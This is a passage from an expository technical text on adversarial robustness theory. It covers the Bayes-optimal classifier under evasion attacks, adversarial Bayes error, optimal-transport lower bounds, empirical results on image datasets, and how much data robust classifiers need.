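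Levi and Dagan also show what happens if the learner knows the distribution too. For any single publicly known distribution, they construct a learner that first checks whether its data appear to come from that distribution. If they do, the learner ignores the data and outputs the best answer for that distribution, which anyone could have worked out in advance. Otherwise it trains as usual, so it remains accurate on other distributions. When the check succeeds, the output reveals nothing about the training records except that they passed. Similarly, an email provider with the full probability table could deploy the Bayes-optimal filter without training on anyone's mail, so a membership attack on that filter would reveal nothing about whose mail the provider held.

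## Whether the Bayes-optimal classifier withstands attack

A provider that deploys the Bayes-optimal filter without training on anyone's mail has no training records to leak, but spammers can still try to evade the filter. The filter flags every email with a link and misclassifies 20% of mail. Suppose every spammer replaces the link with a phone number. All the spam, 40% of mail, then gets through, and the filter still flags the 12% of mail that is legitimate and has a link. Its error rises to 52%, which is worse than random guessing.

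A new filter designed for the altered mail wouldn't do much better:

| Features | Spam before | Spam after | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| only "invoice" | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| only a link | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 |
| both | 0.08 | 0 | 0.06 |

Legitimate mail now outnumbers spam in every row, so the best filter flags nothing and has an error of 40%.

The original filter ignores the word "invoice", so it withstands spammers who only add that word. This is luck, because the proof that the filter is optimal covers only mail that nobody has altered.

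### Adversarial risk

Let N(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker can turn x into, including x itself. The adversarial risk of a classifier g is the probability that this set contains an input that g mislabels:

adversarial risk = P(g(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in N(x))

For images, N(x) usually contains every image within some distance ε of x. In the spam example, it also depends on the label, since only spammers alter their mail. The adversarial Bayes classifier is the rule with the lowest adversarial risk, and that risk is called the adversarial Bayes error. If spammers can drop links, the adversarial Bayes classifier for the spam table flags nothing, and the adversarial Bayes error is 40%. In *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*, Dohmatob (2020) warns against confusing the adversarial Bayes error with the ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier's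 error under attack, which is 52% in the spam example.

The attacker in this definition knows the classifier g completely and each input's true label. Knowing the joint distribution too wouldn't help, because the attacker only needs a version of the input that g mislabels, however rare that version is. Only the defender needs the distribution, to choose g.

Finding the adversarial Bayes classifier is harder than finding g\*, because the label at one input affects the best label at another. For example, whether to flag emails with a link but no "invoice" depends on what the filter does with emails that have neither feature. If it passes them, flagging link-only emails catches no spam, because the spammers drop their links, and it adds false alarms on 6% of mail. If it flags them, flagging link-only emails adds the same false alarms but catches spam that makes up 24% of mail. The earlier proof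 minimised each term of a sum separately, so it doesn't apply here.

### Two Gaussian classes under attack

In the Gaussian example, inputs scatter around μ in one class and around −μ in the other, and the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the nearer centre. Suppose the classes are equally common and an attacker can move each input by a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of up to ε. The most damaging move is directly towards the other centre, which lowers μ·x by ε|μ| for an input from class +1. The classifier then gets the input wrong whenever μ·x was below ε|μ| to begin with. Since μ·x has mean |μ|² and standard deviation σ|μ|,

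error under attack = Φ(−(|μ| − ε)/σ)

With |μ| = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, this is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, compared with 2.3% on unaltered inputs.

No other classifier can do better. An attacker can ignore the classifier and move every input a distance ε towards the opposite class's centre. The altered inputs again form two Gaussian classes, with centres |μ| − ε from the origin. No classifier can have a lower error on these inputs than the ordinary Bayes error, which is given by the formula above. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use this kind of argument in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* to prove that a linear rule is optimal for balanced Gaussian classes.

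So in this example, the ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier is also the best one under attack unless ε exceeds |μ|. With ε = 3, its error would be 84%, while a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an error of 50%.

The change that causes an error of 15.9% can be tiny. In the earlier version with 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of 0.02 or −0.02, moving an input by a distance of 1 means changing each coordinate by 0.01, a hundredth of its standard deviation. Changing each by 0.02 makes the two classes identical.

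When one class is rarer, the best rule under attack differs from the ordinary one. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best rule is still linear, but its boundary moves further towards the rare class. If class +1 makes up 10% of inputs and the other numbers stay the same, the cut-off for μ·x doubles:

| Rule | Cut-off for μ·x | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
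| Best on unaltered inputs | 1.10 | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Best under attack | 2.20 | 1.9% | 7.0% |

The gain comes with more errors on the rare class. Under attack, the second rule misses 54% of that class, compared with 33% for the first. If the defender mainly cares about the rare class, such as fraud, minimising the adversarial risk without weighting the errors could be a poor choice.

When three classes lie in a row, a small change in the class proportions can abruptly change the best linear rule. Dobriban and colleagues give two nearly identical sets of proportions where the best rule uses the middle label for one set and never uses it for the other.

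### A limit on each feature

Many studies limit the change to each feature separately, for example by letting an attacker shift each pixel's brightness by at most a small amount ε. If a feature's class means, μⱼ and −μⱼ, lie within ε of zero, the attacker can remove the difference between them by moving both to zero. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear rule moves every μⱼ towards zero by ε, or sets it to zero if it was already within ε, and uses the results as weights. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that for balanced classes no nonlinear rule does better.

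Suppose one feature has means of 2 and −2, another 10,000 features have means of 0.02 and −0.02, and the standard deviation of each is 1. Let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.05. The best rule under attack then uses only the strong feature:

| Rule | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use all features (Bayes-optimal) | 0.2% | 77% |
| Use only the strong feature | 2.3% | 2.6% |

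Together, the weak features cut the ordinary error by a factor of ten, but an attacker can reverse all of them at once. A defender who knew the distribution and deployed the Bayes-optimal classifier here would therefore do far worse under attack than one who ignored most of the features.

### More than one best rule

Several classifiers can share the lowest adversarial risk and still differ on unaltered inputs. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an example with a single feature. Class −1 makes up 10% of inputs and is spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. Class +1 makes up the other 90% and is spread evenly over the rest of the range from −1 to 1. The attacker can move an input by 1/8.

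| Where the rule answers −1 | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| between −1/4 and 1/4 (Bayes-optimal) | 0% | 20% |
| between −1/8 and 1/8 | 5% | 10% |
| nowhere | 10% | 10% |

The last two rules are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. The attacker can push every input of class −1 out of the middle region, so the labels a rule assigns there don't affect its adversarial risk, but they do affect its ordinary accuracy. Choosing the more accurate of the two rules therefore recovers half of the lost accuracy without reducing robustness.

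Frank treats two adversarial Bayes classifiers as equivalent if every rule that lies between them is also an adversarial Bayes classifier, and calls the adversarial Bayes classifier unique if all of them are equivalent. Uniqueness matters for adversarial training, which fits a model to attacked versions of its training inputs, usually by minimising a smooth convex function in place of the error count. Frank reports a follow-up result that, for distributions with a density, this procedure is guaranteed to approach the lowest adversarial risk, given enough data, exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique.

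For one feature, Frank also derives a condition for the boundaries. If a rule switches from −1 to +1 at a point a, and p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two classes weighted by how common they are, then

p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε)

The attacker can move inputs from either of these points to the boundary, and the two losses are equal at the best boundary. When ε = 0, this is the usual condition that both labels are equally likely. In many of Frank's examples, the new boundary lies within ε of the old one.

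### A lower bound for every classifier

Nobody can write down the adversarial Bayes classifier for photographs, but its error can be described by pairing examples from the two classes. If a spammer can make a spam email identical to a legitimate one, every filter gets at least one of the two wrong. In the spam table, spam without "invoice" makes up 0.28 of all mail, and all of it can be paired with legitimate mail that has neither feature, which makes up 0.30. The remaining spam, 0.12 of all mail, can be paired with legitimate mail that has only the word "invoice", which makes up 0.18. This pairs all the spam, which is 0.40 of all mail, so no filter can have an error below 40% against this attack.

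Bhagoji and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about any two equally common classes. If each input can move by ε, an attacker can make two inputs identical when they are at most 2ε apart. Match every input of one class with an input of the other so that as few pairs as possible are further apart than that, and let C be the share of pairs that are. Then

adversarial Bayes error = (1 − C) / 2

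For example, if the best matching leaves 75% of pairs too far apart, the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack is 12.5%. Finding the best matching is an optimal transport problem. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, which here is 0 for a pair within reach and 1 for any other pair.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof and work out the best classifiers for several one-dimensional families of distributions. Dohmatob extends the lower bound to attacks that can't be described by a distance, such as altering a few pixels, but for these attacks the bound may be lower than any classifier can reach.

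An attacker who knows the distribution and the true labels can also use the matching to attack, by turning the two members of each close pair into the same input. No classifier can then have an error below the bound, including classifiers the attacker has never seen. The Gaussian attacker who moved everything towards the opposite centre was doing this. Knowing the joint distribution therefore guarantees an evasion attacker a minimum amount of damage without any access to the classifier. White-box access allows more damage only when the defender has deployed a classifier worse than the adversarial Bayes classifier, which in practice is nearly always the case.

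With three or more classes, matching pairs of examples isn't enough to find the lowest possible error. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) record every group of examples from different classes that an attacker could turn into one common input, then find that error by linear programming. Their smallest example has one image from each of three equally common classes, and an attacker who can make any two of the images identical but not all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can classify only one image correctly under attack, so its accuracy is at most 1/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time, provided the attacker can't predict its choice. Choosing at random can help only under attack, and only with three or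 more classes.

### What the bounds say about real datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class, and compared it with the performance of adversarially trained networks. As the Euclidean size of the attack grew, the networks fell further behind the best possible classifier, and beyond a certain size (1.5 for CIFAR-10, 3.8 for MNIST) training no longer converged. When they instead limited how much each pixel could change, the minimum error was almost always zero. The exception was a limit of half the brightness range, which lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey.

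Dai and colleagues found larger gaps with more classes. With planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, adversarial training couldn't get the error much below 60% at an attack size where the minimum was close to zero. They also looked up the best models with proven robustness for all ten classes:

| Dataset | Attack size | Error of best certified model | Lowest possible error on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
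| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for four image datasets and found minimum errors above zero, so no classifier could be fully accurate under those attacks, even on its own training images.

All of these minimums apply to a finite set of images, so a minimum of zero doesn't show that the minimum for images in general is zero. On average, the minimum for a sample is lower than the minimum for the population, because the best classifier for a sample can fit that sample's peculiarities. For example, a rule that gives each training image's label to everything within ε of that image has no errors on the sample as long as images from different classes are more than 2ε apart.

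The Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates shows how misleading this can be. Two inputs from opposite classes are typically about 141 apart, because small random differences add up over so many coordinates. Given 2,000 inputs from each class, the calculation would give a minimum error of zero for every attack smaller than about 65, even though the true minimum for the population is already 50% at an attack size of 2. The figures for real datasets show that the networks fit their own training images less robustly than some classifier could, but not that a robust classifier for new images exists.

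### Image datasets with a known optimal classifier

Testing whether the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust requires images whose distribution is known. Richardson and Weiss (2020) generated such images in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class in a set of real images, then drew new images from the fitted models. In this type of model, images lie close to many flat, low-dimensional surfaces, with a little random noise in every pixel. The new images, which are somewhat blurry but realistic, made up 12 tasks with faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and three with handwritten digits. Because the models give an exact probability for every image, the Bayes-optimal classifier is easy to compute. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every task.

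Richardson and Weiss proved that this classifier is robust under a symmetry condition. Roughly, the data must vary by the same amounts along each surface, and the noise around the surfaces must be equally small in both classes. As the noise shrinks, the optimal rule becomes to choose the class with the nearest surface. An attacker then has to move an image by at least half the smallest distance between surfaces of opposite classes, regardless of the number of pixels.

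The classifier is vulnerable if one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Consider a single feature that is centred on zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. If the classes are equally common, the optimal rule assigns values between about −0.03 and 0.03 to class A and has an error of 1.3%. An attacker who can change the feature by 0.031 can push any input from class A out of that interval and raise the error to 52%.

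This kind of vulnerability comes more from the optimal rule than from the data. A rule that answers A between −0.06 and 0.06 has an error of 2.4% on unaltered inputs and only 3.8% under the same attack. The Bayes-optimal classifier puts its boundary right next to class A because a wider interval would slightly increase the error on unaltered inputs, which is the only error it minimizes. The example also shows that generative classifiers, including the diffusion classifiers described earlier, are not guaranteed to be robust. Richardson and Weiss point out that even a classifier based on the true generative model can be arbitrarily vulnerable.

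They tested both situations, using symmetric datasets in which the noise was small and equal everywhere, and asymmetric ones in which each class also had a component with much larger noise. To fool the optimal classifier on male and female faces, an attacker had to change the image by an average Euclidean distance of 3.3 in the symmetric version but only 0.9 in the asymmetric one. After inspecting the images, they judged changes below 1.5 almost invisible and changes of around 3 obvious.

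Then they trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where they knew a robust and accurate classifier existed. Convolutional networks, the standard type of neural network for images, became accurate but vulnerable on all 15 tasks. These are the average changes needed for the smiling task:

| Classifier | Average change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
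| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin on either side, learned a fairly robust rule from the same images when given a radial kernel, which lets the boundary curve. A lack of data therefore can't fully explain the networks' weakness. Making the networks wider and deeper didn't help, and neither did training them on up to a million images. TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, made the networks robust at only one of the settings tried, and there they were considerably less accurate than the optimal classifier.

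An attacker who knew the true distribution and used the Bayes-optimal classifier as a surrogate to plan an attack on the smiling task would conclude that only obvious changes work. The deployed network fails on changes less than a third as large, but the attacker would have to study that network, or one trained like it, to find them.

It is less clear how far this applies to real photographs. Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and found the same order of robustness. But nobody knows the optimal classifier for those images, and on CIFAR-10 the radial support vector machine was on average 7% less accurate than the networks. The support vector machine may also be less robust than it appeared, since a stronger attack might succeed with smaller changes, but the attacks did show that the networks are vulnerable.

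### The case that vulnerability is in the data

Other researchers think vulnerability is hard to avoid in high dimensions, whatever the learning method. Dohmatob summarises a family of arguments that start from a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the inputs of one class follow a standard normal distribution in every coordinate and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of a mislabelled one, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. With 10,000 coordinates, two random inputs are about 141 apart, so almost every input is relatively close to a mislabelled one.

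The theorem is correct, but it applies only when the classifier makes mistakes and the data spread out like this. Its distances are also multiples of the noise's standard deviation. When the noise is tiny compared with the gap between the classes, as in Richardson and Weiss's symmetric case, the optimal classifier makes almost no mistakes for the argument to start from. Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability.

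The transport bounds are stronger evidence, because they apply even to classifiers that are perfect on unaltered inputs. If one class spreads evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1.1 to 2.1, a threshold anywhere in the gap makes no mistakes. But an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can make some inputs from the two classes indistinguishable, and every classifier then has an error of at least 5%. In such cases the weakness comes from the data together with the size of the attack.

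Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how large this unavoidable increase in error can be under Audibert and Tsybakov's smoothness and margin assumptions. They first show that the gap between a classifier's adversarial risk and the ordinary Bayes error has two sources, the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that an attacker can move an input to a point the classifier labels differently. The gap is at most the sum of the two and at least half of it.

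A classifier can't always avoid both giving the less likely label and being open to attack. Suppose the more likely label changes over a short stretch of feature values and then changes back. If the classifier ignores the stretch, it gives the less likely label there. If it follows the change, an attacker can flip the predicted label for inputs near each switch. With smoothness β = 1, ignoring a stretch of width h adds error on the order of h², and following it adds error on the order of the attack size r. A robust classifier should therefore ignore stretches much narrower than √r. For r = 0.01 and features that range from 0 to 1, that means stretches much narrower than about 0.1, leaving constants aside.

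For the hardest distributions that meet the assumptions, with β below 1/α, where α is the margin exponent, the unavoidable cost is on the order of

r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

With β = 1 and α = 1/2, this is r^(3/4), so an attack one sixteenth as large does one eighth as much damage. The damage remains even if the defender knows the distribution exactly.

### How much data a robust classifier needs

A defender who doesn't know the distribution has to learn a robust classifier from examples, which can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued this in 2018 using two balanced Gaussian classes. In this setting, according to Dobriban and colleagues, a single labelled example is enough to build an accurate classifier, but that classifier is easy to attack. In the analysis by Bhagoji and colleagues, if an attacker can change each feature by a fixed fraction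 of its typical class mean, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. A hundred times as many features then require about ten times as many examples.

This is because a learner with few examples has only weak evidence about each feature's mean. Weak evidence from many features adds up to a good classifier, but an attack larger than the learner's estimate for a feature cancels the evidence from that feature. More examples make the estimates larger and more reliable until the attack can no longer cancel them.

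Robustness doesn't always need so much more data. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and any data distribution, the adversarial risk measured on n training examples with p features is within about √(p/n) of the true adversarial risk. Ordinary error has a guarantee of the same order.

Zhang and colleagues find a similar pattern for smooth posteriors. The best achievable adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes error by the sum of two terms. One is the unavoidable increase in risk from the attack, and the other shrinks with more data at the same rate as it would without an attacker. If there are two features, and β = 1 and α = 1/2, the two terms are about equal when r is 1/√n, again ignoring constants. A defender with 10,000 examples therefore gains little from collecting more if attackers can move inputs by much more than 0.01.

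They also show that, for a range of attack sizes, no classifier can learn at the best possible rate both on unaltered inputs and under attack. In one of their examples the penalty is a factor on the order of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million training examples. They propose a classifier that smooths its estimates more than an ordinary one would, and they choose the amount of smoothing by measuring adversarial risk on held-out data. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and three features, its average error over attacks of different sizes was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two neural networks with adversarial training.

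Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier result that comes closer to the informed attacker. In 2021, Xing and colleagues studied an attack that depends on the true posterior but not on the classifier or the input's label. Its damage is on the order of r^(β(1+α)), far less than in the worst case. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, the damage is on the order of 0.001, compared with 0.03 in the worst case.

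Most of that difference comes from the labels. Near the boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so an attacker who doesn't know the right one can only make the classifier choose the slightly less probable one, while an attacker who does know it can cause a mistake every time. By the matching argument, an attacker who knows the distribution and the labels could cause the larger loss in any classifier without seeing it. The larger figure is therefore the relevant one for spam, but interceptors who don't know the labels may be limited to the smaller one.
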